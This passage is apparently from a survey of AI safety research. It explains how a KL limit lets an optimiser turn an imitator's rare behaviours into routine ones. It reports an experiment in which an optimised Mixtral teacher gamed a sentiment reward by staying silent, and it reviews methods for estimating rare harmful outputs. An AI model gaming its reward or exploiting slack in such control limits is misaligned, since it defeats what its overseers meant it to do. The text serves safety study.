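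If the demonstrator never deletes the backup and the imitator deletes it one time in 200, the imitator's excess loss is only 0.005 nats. A policy that always deletes the backup has a KL divergence of $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats, from the imitator, so a limit of 6 nats would allow it, even though its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. In general, a limit of $b$ nats lets an optimiser always do something that the imitator would do with probability $e^{-b}$, which is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats and 1 in 485 million for 20.

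Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns models that only imitate, so this doesn't contradict it. If someone samples from an imitator, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 485 million will almost never appear, but an optimiser can search for it and make it routine. Cohen and Hutter regard systems trained to plan for the long term as far more dangerous than imitators.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problem persists as training data grow. Their result concerns an idealised learner that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such model, there is another that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, and then pursues the reward. The data cannot rule out this second model because they do not contain the event. Its weight is lower only because its program is longer, by a factor of two for each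 extra bit. An optimiser can wait for the event and then switch, with a KL divergence of no more than those extra bits. As data grow, the remaining unprecedented events become more complex, but only extremely slowly.

They tested part of this with the 2023 language model Mixtral-8x7B. An optimised copy played a teacher in a conversation with the original model, which played the student. The teacher received a reward of up to 1 for the positive sentiment of each student reply. Its KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the original model also gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added little divergence.

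| Comparison | Optimised teacher judged better | Original model judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat budget | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20-nat budget | 11.3% | 88.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo made these judgements. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a smaller divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The average divergence per token can therefore be small even when one early switch changes everything after it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested weak systems and that the result was bad rather than catastrophic. They also acknowledge that silence was simple for a reason other than being optimal, whereas their theory requires behaviour that is simple because it is optimal.

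Limiting the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence would be worse. A limit of 1% would let an optimiser give a ruinous action 1% probability even if the base policy copied the demonstrator perfectly. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. With high probability, its chance of taking an action without help never exceeds the demonstrator's chance of taking that action, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. It would also sometimes stop to ask for help, and they accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent a system from using abilities that people lack.

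### Estimating failures too rare to see in tests

In high-stakes settings, developers need to know the probability of a particular failure, which average loss does not provide. Estimating it by sampling becomes impractical when the failure is rare. If 1,000 tests show no failures, the true rate could still be 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all of them 5% of the time. Confirming a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure.

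Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring the probability that a query leads to a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. For a fixed answer, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling. They then use the ten highest probabilities in a small test set to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

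The forecast relies on a regular pattern among the riskiest queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability of a harmful answer that one query in $n$ exceeds, then $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. For example, if it is 16 for one query in 100 and 8 for one in 1,000, it should be 4 for one in 10,000 and 2 for one in 100,000. These values correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 9 million, 0.03%, 1.8% and 13.5%. A small test could therefore miss the problem, although a few queries in a large deployment would often produce harmful answers.

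Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used the extremes in sets of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the extremes.

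They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful answer, this chance is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ over all $n$ queries. A million queries with a one-in-a-million probability each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

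The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the test set, while public language models receive billions of queries a day.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate much smaller probabilities in much simpler cases. They estimate how often a given token will be a model's most likely next token when inputs come from a known distribution. One group of methods, called importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the network's internal state for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that 1,000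 real inputs yield a million artificial internal states.

In two sets of results, each averaged over eight kinds of input, the two importance-sampling methods had errors between 2.2 and 3.3. QLD had errors of 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess had errors of 6.5 and 6.9.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens and therefore estimates their probability as zero. This is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. One standard error measure becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, so earlier work first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

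Parulekar and Liu instead build a proper scoring rule from the weight function

$$\omega(t) = (t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a new parameter that sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the penalty is 6.7 for underestimating a probability by a factor of ten and 1.4 for overestimating it by the same factor. The penalty is larger for underestimates when $\alpha$ is above 1.5 and for overestimates when it is below 1.5.

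They also introduce an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion becomes nine steps with a probability of 10% each. The algorithm keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. On target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, when overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a model with two layers. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer checking for a catastrophic failure might choose it even though it is less accurate.

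These experiments used small models and single-token events. A harmful act by a large model usually takes many tokens, and many different sequences can have the same effect. The tester also has to name the event in advance, so none of these methods gives a probability for a failure nobody has thought of.
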